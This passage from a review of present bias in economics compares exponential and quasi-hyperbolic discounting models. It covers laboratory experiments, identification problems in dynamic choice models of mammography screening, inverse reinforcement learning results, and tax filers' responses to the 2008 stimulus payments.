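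The students also stated the smallest amount they would accept at the sooner date in place of $25 at the later one, a choice that neither method had used. The average answer was $22.36, and both methods predicted it to within 12 cents. They predicted individual answers less well. When the convex budgets predicted $1 more for one student than for another, the first student's answer was only about 23 cents higher. The double price list's predictions had no clear relationship with the answers.

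Andreoni and colleagues also tested the treatment of noise. Their price-list model used a rule equivalent to softmax choice over the logarithm of utility, with a separate random draw for each row. In simulations from the fitted model, 86% of people switched back and forth within a list, but none of the 64 real students did. People filling in an ordered list probably choose one switching point and answer every row to match, so six rows provide much less independent evidence than they would under softmax.

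Ericson and colleagues (2015) used cross-validation on choices between sooner and later payments to compare exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with simpler models, in which people compare the options feature by feature. In the best-performing models, the chance of waiting depends on how much larger the later payment is, in dollars and as a percentage, and on how much longer it takes, in days and as a percentage. These models predicted held-out choices better than any of the three discounting models.

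A comparison rule of this kind contains no discount function, so there is no β to correct and no obvious way to separate what a person values from how they choose. If people choose like this, an analyst with a more accurate model would know less about their preferences. The rule also depends on how an experimenter presents the options, and many decisions outside the laboratory do not come as two amounts and two dates side by side.

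Wulff and van den Bos (2018) reanalysed the data and objected to judging the models on choices pooled across people. Pooling can mislead. Suppose everyone in a group discounts exponentially, half with δ = 0.9 and half with δ = 0.5. The group's average weight on a reward is 0.70 after one period, 0.53 after two and 0.43 after three. It falls by 30% in the first period, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, so the average looks present-biased although nobody in the group is. The same objection applies to any β estimated for a whole group from choices made on a single day.

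Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, did estimate each person separately. They asked 27 New York University students what future amount would be as good as a given amount today, for sums up to $100 and delays from three days to six months. Their model gives a future payment of y dollars a present value of

βy × D(t) − b

where D(t) is a discount curve that can be exponential, hyperbolic or something else, and b is a fixed cost of having to wait at all. With β below 1, people lose a constant share of any future payment. With b above 0, they lose the same number of dollars however large the payment is.

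The data favoured the fixed cost, which averaged about $4. When the model also had a free β, the estimates of β averaged 1.06 and never fell below 0.92. Unlike β alone, a fixed cost also explains why people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, since $4 is 40% of a $10 payment but only 4% of a $100 one.

Seven of the students gave the highest permitted answer to all 30 questions, so their estimates mostly reflect the limits on the answer sheet. Six of them have identical estimates, and the seventh's are nearly the same. Leaving these seven out lowers the average fixed cost to about $3.30 and brings the average β to 1.01, so the main finding still holds. But it comes from a small group, and Benhabib and colleagues compared the models on the same answers they had used to fit them.

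The two models differ most on large sums, which the experiment did not include. A promise of $1,000 is worth at most $800 today with β = 0.8, but up to $996 with a fixed cost of $4. A fixed cost of this size could cause someone to put off a small errand but would hardly affect a decision about retirement savings. The fixed cost might also come from doubt about whether the cheque would arrive, which is a belief about the experiment rather than a preference about time.

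### Complexity and changing preferences

People may also depart from exponential discounting because the arithmetic is hard. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) asked participants to value payments that shrink by a fixed percentage several times but arrive immediately. Time preference cannot affect these answers, because nobody has to wait. The participants still produced the patterns that economists usually attribute to present bias and hyperbolic discounting. Those who made larger errors on these problems also made more anomalous choices about real delays.

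Suppose, for example, that someone truly discounts by 1% a week but finds delayed payments hard to value, so they settle halfway between the correct answer and a default guess of 70% of the amount. They value a payment one week away at 84.5% of its size and a payment a year away at about 65%. Their valuation falls by 15.5% over the first week, then by only about 23% of what remains over the next 51 weeks together. Someone fitting a quasi-hyperbolic model would attribute most of the first drop to a β of about 0.85, although the person has no special concern for the present.

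The complexity explanation works best for experiments that compare short and long delays on a single day. It explains less well why some people plan to do 30 transcriptions tomorrow and then choose fewer when tomorrow comes, because the question is about equally complicated both times and practice should make the second answer more accurate. Complexity could therefore account for much of the apparent present bias in price lists, while most of the effort results would still be evidence of present bias.

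Optimism is a more natural rival explanation for these broken work plans. A person may plan a lot of work for next week because they expect more free time than they ever have, then cut back on the day even without present bias (β = 1). One effort experiment tested this by giving people information about their own past choices, which should affect an optimist and a naive present-biased agent differently. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of the broken plans and were consistent with optimism.

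Preferences may also change from one date to another. Suppose someone discounts exponentially in January with δ = 0.95 per month. They prefer $100 in March to $92 in February, since a month's delay reduces the value of the $100 to $95. If their δ has fallen to 0.90 by February, they take the $92. The analyst sees a reversal and infers a β of about 0.95, although the person discounted exponentially both times.

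Cheung and colleagues, drawing on work by Yoram Halevy, separate three properties that exponential discounting usually combines. Preferences are stationary if a person's ranking of two payments does not change when both move further away. They are time-invariant if the ranking does not depend on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the person keeps to an earlier ranking as the dates approach. The person in the example is stationary at every moment but neither time-invariant nor time-consistent.

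To identify the cause, the analyst also asks a third question in January, offering $92 immediately or $100 in February. The person with the drifting δ waits, because the $100 is worth $95 to them, whereas someone with a constant δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.9 takes the $92. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of the same decisions in weeks one and two cannot distinguish these cases by itself. The effort experiments in which participants make choices about both today's work and later work in the same session can distinguish them more easily.

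Holloway (2024), in *Essays on Human Behavior*, surveyed people seven times over twelve weeks and found that they became more impatient. This change could explain nearly three-quarters of the time-inconsistency in the data. Models that allowed for it fitted the choices better overall than the standard exponential and present-biased models, and they described most individuals best.

The form of the drift is less certain. Holloway also tried a model in which the drift dies out as people settle down. On the combined data, this model did no better than a present-biased model without drift, but it described a large share of individuals better. A stricter test would be to fit the drift to the first few surveys and use it to predict the later ones.

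Drift also changes which inference about values is correct. If someone is present-biased, the long-run criterion favors the plan they made in advance. If they have instead become less patient since January, their February choice may reflect what they now want, and overruling it would impose a preference they no longer have.

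## Mammography decisions: telling present bias apart from dislike of the task

Laboratory experimenters can ask people in advance how much work they will do and ask again on the day, but medical records rarely contain such pairs of answers. A woman who misses a breast screening may dislike the procedure, doubt that it would help her, or intend to go and keep putting it off. Her record is the same in all three cases, even though they imply different things about her values. If she dislikes screening enough, skipping it may be right for her, but if she keeps postponing it, she may be missing something she wants.

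In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) developed a method for estimating present bias and naivety from ordinary choice data and applied it to women's decisions about mammography. Their data probably come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans whose bibliography lists the 2010 working paper of the same title.

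### Three selves in one model

The model is dynamic logit with present bias added. A woman in state s, which could include her age and health, values option a, before its random shock, at

W(s, a) = r(s, a) + βδ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

She believes that her later selves will choose in the same way, but with a different present bias, β̃:

Z(s, a) = r(s, a) + β̃δ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) is the long-run value she expects from state s onward if her later selves follow Z, with each further period discounted by δ alone. W describes what she does, Z what she thinks she will do later, and V how she values the results without present bias. β̃ equals β for a sophisticated woman and 1 for a naive one.

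The analyst sees how often women in each state go for screening and how their states change afterwards. With α set to 1, the log-odds of going equal the difference in W between going and staying away, so the analyst can calculate this difference for each state from the choice frequencies. The analyst still can't tell from those frequencies how much of the difference comes from r and how much from discounting.

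*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves that, for sophisticated agents, exactly one set of utilities reproduces all the choice frequencies, whatever β and δ the analyst assumes. An exponential model with unrestricted utilities therefore fits as well as a present-biased one, and new choices of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. The result depends on setting the utility of one option, such as staying away, to zero in every state. Data on choices and states cannot test that assumption, although it affects some predictions about new policies.

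### A variable that changes the future but not the appointment

Fang and Wang use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some variable affects what happens to a woman later but not how much she likes or dislikes each option today. Two women who differ only in this variable have the same r(s, a) but different chances of moving to each future state, so any difference in their choices must come from those chances.

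A two-state example with invented numbers shows how this helps. A woman decides about screening in years 1 and 2, and cares only about her health in year 3, when good health is worth 5 units more than poor health. If she is in good health now, screening raises her chance of good health a year later from 50% to 90%. If she is in poor health, the chance is 10% either way. The exclusion restriction is that the unpleasantness of the appointment lowers her utility by the same amount, c, in both states.

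In year 2, a woman in good health gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 units a year later by going, so her log-odds of going are −c + 2βδ. For a woman in poor health, they are −c. Suppose 61% of the women in good health go and 27% of those in poor health do, which gives log-odds of 0.44 and −1. Then c is 1, and the gap of 1.44 equals 2βδ, so βδ is 0.72.

Data from the women in good health alone cannot separate discounting from dislike of the task, because their attendance fits c = 1 with βδ = 0.72 and c = 1.56 with no discounting equally well. Comparing the two groups helps because dislike lowers attendance in both, while discounting weakens only the response to the benefit.

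The comparison can still go wrong if the exclusion restriction is false. Suppose women in poor health find the appointment more frightening, so that its disutility for them is 1.56 instead of 1. Their log-odds fall to −1.56, the gap grows to 2, and the analyst concludes that βδ is 1, meaning that the women don't discount the future, when in fact they do.

Doubt about the benefit is also a problem, because the model assumes that women know the true probabilities. A woman with βδ = 1 might think that screening raises her chance of good health by 28.8 percentage points when the true figure is 40. Her log-odds in good health would be −1 + 0.288 × 5 = 0.44, as before, so the analyst would again infer a βδ of 0.72 and mistake her doubt for discounting. The exclusion restriction therefore separates dislike of the task from discounting and doubt, but it does not separate discounting from doubt.

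Choices in year 2 also identify only the product βδ, much as choices on the day identified only βv in the one-off task. To separate β from δ, the analyst needs choices from year 1. Screening in year 1 improves a woman's chance of good health in year 2, which in turn improves her chances for year 3. An exponential planner with δ = 0.72 and a present-biased woman with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 both multiply the value of good health in year 2 by 0.72. For year 3, the present-biased woman multiplies it by 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52 for the exponential planner, so she has more reason to be screened in year 1.

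The table gives the share of women in good health who go for screening. Among women in poor health, the share is 27% in both years for every planner.

| Planner | β | δ | Goes in year 1 | Goes in year 2 | Share expected in year 1 for year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.72 | 40.0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Sophisticated | 0.8 | 0.9 | 44.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Naive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 44.2% | 60.8% | 69.0% |

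All three planners dislike the appointment equally and behave identically in year 2. In year 1, exponential and present-biased women differ by four percentage points, while sophisticated and naive present-biased women differ by a tenth of a point.

### The dispute over identification

Fang and Wang claimed that exclusion restrictions are generally enough to identify everything in the model, including β̃. They argued by counting equations. The choice frequencies supply one equation for each unknown utility, which leaves β, β̃ and δ undetermined. If the exclusion restrictions add at least four more equations, there are more equations than unknowns, and their Proposition 2 states that almost all data sets generated by the model then identify all its parameters. For a yes-or-no choice, an excluded variable with five values is enough.

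Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, concluded that this proposition is void. Fang and Wang's proof relies on the transversality theorem, a result about systems of smooth equations. The theorem implies that, under a technical condition, a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for almost any data. Fang and Wang reasoned that the system must have at least one solution for data generated by the model, the true parameters, and concluded that there is only one.

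The mistake is in that last step. The theorem applies to "almost any" data, which leaves out the exceptional data that satisfy more equations than there are unknowns, so it doesn't show how many solutions the equations have for those data. Suppose a model implies that three measured quantities all equal a + b. Almost any three numbers would contradict the model, but if all three are 5, the analyst learns only that a + b = 5. If another model implies that two measured quantities both equal a, data that fit it do reveal a. Both models have one more equation than unknowns, so counting equations cannot show whether the data determine the unknowns.

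Abbring and Daljord also note that Fang and Wang never checked the technical condition. The omission makes little difference, because the theorem does not apply if the condition fails.

Their objection to the proof does not show that the mammography estimates are wrong. In their later paper with Iskhakov, they write that Fang and Wang's model may still be identified. They also defend Marc Chan's study of welfare benefits, which builds on the same intuition, and think their own results support it. But in 2019 they called the identification of partially naive preferences an open question. While it remains open, another combination of β, β̃, δ and utilities might explain the women's choices just as well but imply a different reason for their missed screenings.

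### Identified, but hard to measure

Abbring and colleagues made more progress by assuming that people are sophisticated, meaning that they correctly predict their own later choices. This let them replace those predictions with the observed choice frequencies. Each exclusion restriction then becomes a polynomial equation in β and δ, with no unknown utilities.

Two such equations leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ, unless the equations share a common factor, as they do when one is a multiple of the other. In a problem with no final period, the number of pairs is at most the square of the number of states. In the three-year screening example, only one pair remains. Once the analyst has β and δ, they can calculate the utilities.

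This holds when the analyst knows the choice frequencies exactly. Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with six states, a million agents, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. Their method recovered both parameters from the exact frequencies. They then drew 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error, and the estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the method estimated the product fairly well but each factor poorly.

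The reason is that β and δ are nearly interchangeable in these equations. Over three periods, the equations contain terms in βδ, β²δ² and βδ², and only the last changes if β and δ vary while their product stays fixed. Its effect is hard to separate from the others in a finite sample. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to the same process, they estimated δ at 0.40 with high precision. An analyst who saw only that estimate would be right about the step from now to the next period, but would think that each later period also cuts the value of a reward by 60%, when the true figure is 50%.

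The same ambiguity may arise in data on margarine purchases. The price of a rival brand should not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys, but it does help to predict future prices. The rival's price also matters more to a household that expects to get attached to whatever it buys now. Assuming that this price does not affect current enjoyment gives 3,400 pairs of states in which current utility should be equal. An exponential model fitted with these restrictions gives a δ of about 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means that households barely consider next month, but a low β combined with a higher δ could also produce the figure. Abbring and colleagues estimated a present-biased version too, but withheld the results because the data are proprietary.

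They conclude that exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals poorly. The restrictions reveal a reversal only indirectly, when the δ and utilities that explain one comparison fail to explain another. This failure is evidence of present bias only if the restrictions on utility are correct, because utilities that change over time can produce the same pattern.

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead identifies a single β and a single δ for sophisticated agents from how their behaviour changes as a final period approaches. If the utility of each option stays the same from period to period, changes in behaviour must come from changes in what lies ahead.

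The conditions are demanding. With J states, the analyst needs at least J − 1 pairs of options or states with equal utility, and at least 3J − 1 periods of data, so two states require five periods and five states require fourteen. Certain matrices built from the data must also have full rank, which the analyst can check. For screening, the assumption of constant utility would mean that a woman's dislike of the appointment does not change as she gets older.

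Tsubota tested the method on simulated agents with five states and sixteen periods. One option's utility was linear in the state, and the other's was zero.

| Parameter | True value | Average estimate, 2,000 agents | Average estimate, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in state 0 | 0.50 | 0.494 (0.026) | 0.496 (0.012) |
| Change in utility per state | −0.20 | −0.199 (0.009) | −0.199 (0.004) |
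| δ | 0.90 | 0.819 (0.288) | 0.890 (0.152) |
| β | 0.85 | 0.795 (0.302) | 0.830 (0.197) |

The standard errors are in parentheses. Even with 10,000 agents, an estimate of β one standard error above its average would exceed 1, so a single study of this size could easily fail to detect the bias. The utility estimates are far more precise, probably because nothing follows the last period, so choices made then reveal the utilities directly. An analyst could therefore recover the reward well while remaining unsure about the planner, which is rare. The utility estimates may be a little better than they would be in practice, since Tsubota started the search for the utilities within 5% of their true values and assumed the correct linear form.

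### Asking people what they expect to do

Neither approach deals with partial naivety. Abbring and colleagues assume that the agent's predictions are correct, and Tsubota points out that β̃ depends on what a person expects to choose, which choice data do not show. However, Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, in a study of the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, showed that a particular set of exclusion restrictions identifies partially naive preferences in a three-period model.

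Stated expectations could supply some of the missing information. In the screening example, the year 1 choices of naive and sophisticated women differ by only 0.1 percentage points. But when women in good health in year 1 are asked how likely they are to go in year 2 if they stay healthy, the naive ones answer 69% and the sophisticated ones 61%. Both groups then go 61% of the time. The answers help only if women report their expectations honestly, and a woman who wrongly expects more free time next year would also overestimate her attendance without being present-biased.

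Demand for commitment, meaning a willingness to restrict one's own future choices with no immediate payoff, is another source of evidence. Abbring and colleagues think it may be more promising than exclusion restrictions, because it is a direct response to expecting one's preferences to reverse. They knew of no one who had yet used it formally to identify a dynamic choice model.

A refusal to commit is harder to interpret. Suppose a sophisticated woman in the example is offered, in year 1, a binding appointment for year 2. If she is in good health by then, the appointment is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.05 by her long-run preferences. Leaving the decision until year 2 is worth 3.41, because she can still cancel if going would be especially inconvenient that day. She would therefore turn down the commitment even though she is present-biased (β = 0.8) and knows it.

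### When the discount function is known

Skalse and Abate show that in inverse reinforcement learning, no amount of observed behaviour would be enough to identify what a person should do by another standard of discounting, even if all these difficulties disappeared and the analyst knew exactly how the person discounts.

The gym example shows why. The person has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and the analyst knows both. The first reward below is the original one. In the second, everything that happens inside the gym is 30 units worse and buying a membership is 15 units better.

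| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Benefit one period after exercising | 30 | 30 |
| Going home from inside the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Going home at the start | 0 | 0 |

To a naive person, buying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6 under the original reward and 14 + 0.5 × (−16) = 6 under the altered one. Inside the gym, going home is worth 1 unit more than exercising under both rewards. The two rewards therefore give identical choice probabilities at every step, as they also do for a sophisticated person. But the long-run criterion sets β to 1, which makes buying and exercising worth 13 under the original reward and −2 under the altered one. By that criterion, the person should join and exercise in the first case and stay away in the second.

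For an exponential planner with δ = 1, the purchase would have to become 30 units better to keep behaviour the same, and the best plan would not change. For the present-biased person, 15 units are enough because β halves the weight of everything after the purchase.

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions of this result (theorems 8 and 9). Both apply to environments that always end within a fixed number of steps, and to agents who make softmax choices and are resolute, naive or sophisticated planners.

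Theorem 8 applies when the observed person's discount function and the one the analyst wants to apply differ, even slightly, at some delay no longer than the number of states minus one. In at least one environment, every reward then has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the analyst's discount function. If the observed person's discounting is not exponential over those delays, some counterpart also has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting.

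Theorem 9 covers almost every environment but requires a more specific difference between the two discount functions, which must give different weights to a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one. The environment must also be non-trivial, meaning that the agent's choice of action can affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. Every reward then has a misleading counterpart of the same kind. For the optimal policy of an exponential planner, the first condition is met when the planner's δ differs from the observed person's one-step weight.

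A quasi-hyperbolic person weights a reward one step away by βδ, while the long-run criterion weights it by δ. These weights differ whenever β is below 1, so theorem 9 applies to the welfare standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend. Even an analyst who knows β and δ exactly cannot fit a model to the person's behaviour, set β to 1 and trust the resulting advice.

The theorems allow any reward, including implausible ones, so some inferences may still be possible under stricter assumptions about rewards. The altered reward describes someone who loves signing up for gyms and hates being inside them, even while leaving. The analyst can rule it out by assuming that going home feels the same whether or not the person has just bought a membership. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, and the analyst has to defend it with evidence from outside the observed behaviour.

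Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an analyst who does not know the planner cannot solve the problem by choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward that explains what a person did. As Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise the result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method that learns both parts from a single stream of behaviour and favours joint simplicity will always allow degenerate solutions. For example, a woman who misses every screening could be described as a perfect planner whose only goal is to miss screenings. This description is very simple and fits her record exactly, even if she has been meaning to go for years.

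## Tax filing: a test on a policy change the models had not seen

Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2023), in *Procrastination in the Field*, studied about 22,000 low-income tax filers in Boston. They fitted an exponential and a present-biased model to filing data from three ordinary years, then used both to predict how filers would respond to the 2008 stimulus payments. According to the published abstract, the present-biased model predicted the response better. The estimates below come from their 2017 draft, where they reach the same conclusion.

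### File today or wait

The data come from 22 centres that offer free help with tax returns. The average filer was 38, had an income of about $17,000 and was due a refund of about $1,420. Records at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually show only when the agency processed a return, which is a poor guide to filing dates during the April rush. The centres instead recorded when a volunteer started the return or sent it off. Martinez and colleagues left out people who owed tax, since they have a good reason to wait until the deadline.

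Filing resembles the one-off task with c = 8, because the effort comes today and the refund later. On each of the 65 days when the centres are open, a person who hasn't filed can either file at a cost c and receive a refund b after m days, or wait. Martinez and colleagues set m at 14 for direct deposit and 21 for a paper cheque. Each day's choice also depends on a shock that the analyst can't see, such as a free afternoon or a sick child. This is the dynamic logit model from earlier, with utility in dollars and α = 1. Anyone who hasn't filed before the last day files then.

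### What an exponential planner would do

To decide whether to file today, the person needs to know what it is worth to reach tomorrow without having filed. The analyst can work this out from how often people file tomorrow. If p′ is the probability of filing tomorrow, the value of arriving there unfiled is

V = δ^m b − c − log p′

When filing tomorrow is certain, p′ is 1, its log is 0, and V is just the value of filing then. When only 3% of people file, −log 0.03 is about 3.5, so the chance to wait for a better day adds $3.50. A low filing rate therefore reveals that waiting is valuable. Substituting V into the comparison between filing today and waiting gives

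log-odds of filing today = (1 − δ)(δ^m b − c) + δ log p′

To estimate p′, Martinez and colleagues divided filers into ten groups by refund size and calculated the share of those still waiting to file in each group who filed each day. They used the next day's share as p′, which assumes that people correctly forecast their own chances of filing. They then searched for the δ and c that made the filing dates of 2005 to 2007 most probable.

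To predict what the exponential planner would do, the researchers worked backwards from the last day of the season instead of using the observed shares. They set the probability of filing on that day to 1, used it to calculate the probability for the day before, and continued back to the start of the season. Any gap between these probabilities and the real ones is a failure of the whole exponential model, including its assumptions about costs and shocks.

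The estimated cost of filing was $3.34, and the estimated δ was 0.536 per day. This is the extreme impatience among tax filers that DellaVigna cites. Taken literally, it means that a $1,420 refund is worth 23 cents today if it is due by direct deposit in 14 days, and less than a third of a cent if it is due by cheque in 21 days.

Someone this impatient also hardly reacts to a deadline until it is a day or two away. If we ignore the days when the centres are closed, the fitted model predicts that a person expecting $1,420 by cheque has a 3.4% chance of filing a week before the deadline, 7.7% two days before and 17.5% the day before. Across all filers, the observed chances on those days were 5.8, 31.9 and 32.5 percentage points higher than predicted. About 82% more people filed in the seven days before the deadline than the model predicted.

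Martinez and colleagues tried several changes to make the exponential model fit better. Assuming that people spread their refund over 30 days raises δ to 0.634, but the average gap in the last week only falls from 15.7 to 14.1 points. Making each extra dollar worth less than the one before also helps little. Letting δ differ by race shrinks the gap to 5.6 points, but that version gets the relationship between refunds and filing dates badly wrong.

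### Fitting the present-biased planner

The present-biased filers in the model are naive, so the observed filing shares can't stand in for their beliefs. Martinez and colleagues instead chose values for δ and c and worked backwards from the deadline to find what an exponential planner with those values would do. This gives the naive person's forecast, p_E′, of their chance of filing tomorrow. Their actual behaviour today is then

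log-odds of filing today = β(1 − δ)δ^m b − (1 − βδ)c + βδ log p_E′

The only parameter left to estimate is β. Martinez and colleagues estimated it for six combinations of δ and c and preferred the combination with the highest likelihood, which gave a β of 0.92.

| Planner | β | δ | Cost of filing | Log-likelihood | Observed minus predicted chance of filing, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.536 | $3.34 | −65,402 | 15.7 points |
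| Exponential, δ fixed | 1 | 0.99999 | $2,199 | −66,181 | −0.7 points |
| Present-biased, δ and cost fixed | 0.92 | 0.99999 | $3 | −66,023 | 4.8 points |
| Present-biased, δ and cost fixed | 0.81 | 0.9999 | $10 | −70,483 | 16.2 points |

The last column averages the daily gaps over the seven days before the deadline.

Martinez and colleagues say that the present-biased model fits better in-sample, yet the impatient exponential model has the highest likelihood. The likelihoods aren't really comparable, because the exponential model's likelihood uses the observed filing share for the next day, which carries information about the coming rush. The present-biased model has to generate the rush by itself. In the last column, both models work backwards from the deadline, and the preferred present-biased model does much better than the impatient exponential one.

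But this success depends on δ. A δ of 0.99999 per day means discounting by about 0.4% a year. With δ = 0.9999, or about 4% a year, the present-biased model fails to predict the rush as badly as the impatient exponential model does. The estimate of β also varies. With δ at 0.99999, it is 0.98 for costs of $2 and $5, and 0.99 for a cost of $10.

### The payments of 2008

In February 2008, Congress approved payments that ranged from $300 to $1,200 for most recipients. About 90% of the people who filed at the centres that year qualified. Filing early didn't bring the money sooner, because the payment date depended on a person's social security number. But filers may have thought it did, because the IRS wrote on a web page that the payment would normally come one to two weeks after the tax refund. To make their predictions, Martinez and colleagues assumed that people expected the payment 14 days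 after the refund.

They then worked out who would have qualified in 2005 to 2007 under the 2008 rules. If the payments encouraged earlier filing, the filing dates of those who qualified should have become earlier in 2008 relative to everyone else's. The table shows this relative change in days. Negative values mean earlier filing, and standard errors for the observed values are in parentheses.

| Controls | Observed | Exponential prediction | Error | Present-biased prediction | Error |
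|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.92 (0.98) | −0.30 | 1.62 | −2.35 | 0.43 |
| Refund, income, direct deposit | −1.65 (0.98) | −0.07 | 1.57 | −2.14 | 0.49 |
| Also family and income details that set the payment | −1.77 (0.98) | −0.06 | 1.70 | −2.15 | 0.39 |

The present-biased model's error is less than a third of the exponential model's in every row. Neither model was fitted to the 2008 data, so the present-biased model's extra parameter gives it no automatic advantage. When Martinez and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the payments had come in 2007, they found a change of only 0.37 days (standard error 1.05), so an earlier trend is unlikely to explain the 2008 change.

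The estimate of the response is imprecise, however. Its 95% interval runs from nearly four days earlier to no change and includes both predictions. The best estimate favours the present-biased model, but the result would not be very surprising if the exponential prediction were correct.

It is also unclear what filers believed about the payment. The IRS updated the web page in July, after the filing season. In February, it had sent taxpayers a notice that payments would start in May. Someone who filed in early February and read the notice had no reason to expect the money within a few weeks.

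The payments also changed who filed. *The Persistent Reduction in Poverty from Filing a Tax Return* uses eligibility for the payments as a source of variation in whether people filed a 2007 return. If new filers tended to file earlier or later than existing filers, the average filing date would change even if nobody changed when they filed. Martinez and colleagues excluded people with no taxable income and no refund, most of whom appeared in 2008, but this removes only the most obvious new filers.

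### Present bias or patience?

The two models differ in δ as well as β. The exponential planner has a δ of 0.536 and the present-biased planner has a δ of 0.99999, so the difference in their test results could come from patience rather than present bias. An analyst can check this by setting β to 1 in the present-biased model while keeping its δ and cost. The table compares the three planners for someone expecting $1,420 by cheque, again ignoring closed days.

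| Days before the deadline | Exponential, δ = 0.536, c = $3.34 | Present-biased, β = 0.92, δ = 0.99999, c = $3 | Exponential, δ = 0.99999, c = $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.4% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 29.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 44.3% | 50.4% |

The patient exponential planner also rushes at the deadline, slightly more than the present-biased one. Each day of delay costs this planner only 0.00001 × $1,417, or about 1.4 cents, so it makes sense to wait for a convenient day, as it did in the ten-day task when costs varied.

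The draft's estimates also show that the naive person's forecast, which is exactly what the patient exponential planner would do, is close to what the present-biased person does. Among people who filed in the last seven days before the deadline, the average forecast chance of having filed already was 95.04%, and the average chance under present bias was 94.85%. Martinez and colleagues count 71% of these late filers as potential procrastinators, but someone qualifies if the forecast exceeds the modelled chance by any amount.

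The response to the stimulus payments doesn't distinguish the patient exponential planner from the present-biased one either. The patient exponential planner's chance of filing falls by about 1.4% a day over the season. An extra $600 increases the decline to about 2% a day and moves the average filing date about two days earlier, which is as close to the observed 1.92 days as the present-biased prediction. The impatient planner hardly responds, because money that is weeks away is worth almost nothing to them.

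Martinez and colleagues consider a patient exponential planner but reject it because the estimated cost of filing is too high. With δ at 0.99999, the estimate is $2,199 (standard error $667), which looks absurd for an hour or two at a tax centre. But a patient person will incur this cost eventually, so it affects when they file only through the tiny saving from putting it off for a day. At this δ, the difference between a cost of $2,199 and one of $3 changes the gain from filing today by about two cents.

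Exponential estimates in an appendix to the draft support this reading. They assume that refunds arrive immediately, which hardly matters to a planner this patient. With δ = 0.999999 and a cost of $10, the log-likelihood is −66,182, almost the same as for the model with the $2,199 cost. An analyst can therefore assume a very patient planner with a much smaller cost and fit the data almost as well.

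Allowing β to differ from 1 still improves the likelihood a little. Judging by the standard error of 0.011, fixing β at 1 while keeping the preferred δ and cost would lower the log-likelihood by roughly 25 points, or less than 0.002 per person in the sample of roughly 16,000. That difference is statistically detectable if the rest of the model is right, but an error in the assumed shocks could easily produce one as large.

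The published abstract says that models without present bias predict responses inaccurately. The draft's estimates show this for the very impatient exponential planner, but they don't show that a patient one would also predict inaccurately.

These planners imply very different values. With δ = 0.536, filers barely care about a refund worth a month's income. With a cost of $2,199, the average person would rather never file, and files only because the model requires it. The present-biased planner with β = 0.92 values the same refund at about $1,306 on the day and wants to file, but is slightly too willing to leave it until tomorrow. The patient exponential planner with a $3 cost also wants to file and makes no mistake by waiting. If δ is 0.99999, a present-biased person who files 30 days late loses only about 43 cents by the long-run criterion, apart from any change in how inconvenient filing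 is that day.

### What if the distribution of costs is unknown?

All these estimates assume that the daily shocks follow a particular distribution with a fixed spread. Without that assumption, dates alone say much less.

Suppose a person must finish a task by the last of three days, and the cost each day is low, medium or high with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The delayed benefit is the same whichever day they act, δ is 1, and there is no other noise. An analyst sees that 30% of people act on the first day and 50% of the rest act on the second.

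An exponential planner with costs of 2, 5 and 8 would behave this way. The average cost on the last day is 5.6, so on the second day the person acts if the cost is low or medium. On the first day, the expected cost of waiting is 4.4, so they act only if the cost is low. A naive planner with β = 0.8 and costs of 2, 4 and 8 produces the same pattern. The corresponding averages are 5.4 and 4.1. Multiplied by β, these become 4.32 and 3.28, so the medium cost of 4 is low enough to act on the second day but not on the first. To tell the two planners apart, the analyst would have to know whether a moderately inconvenient day has a cost of 4 or 5.

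Heidhues and Strack prove this in general for cases where each day's payoff is drawn independently from the same distribution. Their result covers any record in which the chance of acting, among those who haven't yet acted, never falls as the deadline approaches. For any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs makes a fully naive planner produce exactly that record, and the same is true of a sophisticated planner. A steeper rush near the deadline therefore doesn't imply a lower β.

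Martinez and colleagues can estimate β only because they fix the distribution. Differences in refunds and the 2008 payments add some information, but mainly about how much people mind waiting another day for money. That helps rule out δ = 0.536 but is less useful for estimating β, because a β of 0.92 changes the effect of an extra dollar on the gain from filing a day sooner by only 8%.

In one simulation, Martinez and colleagues make the shocks 60 times as large as before and set δ = 0.99, and the exponential model roughly reproduces the observed pattern. But someone with a 3% chance of filing would then file only on a day that was $210 more convenient than average. The researchers find this implausible for people who earn about $9 an hour, which seems right.

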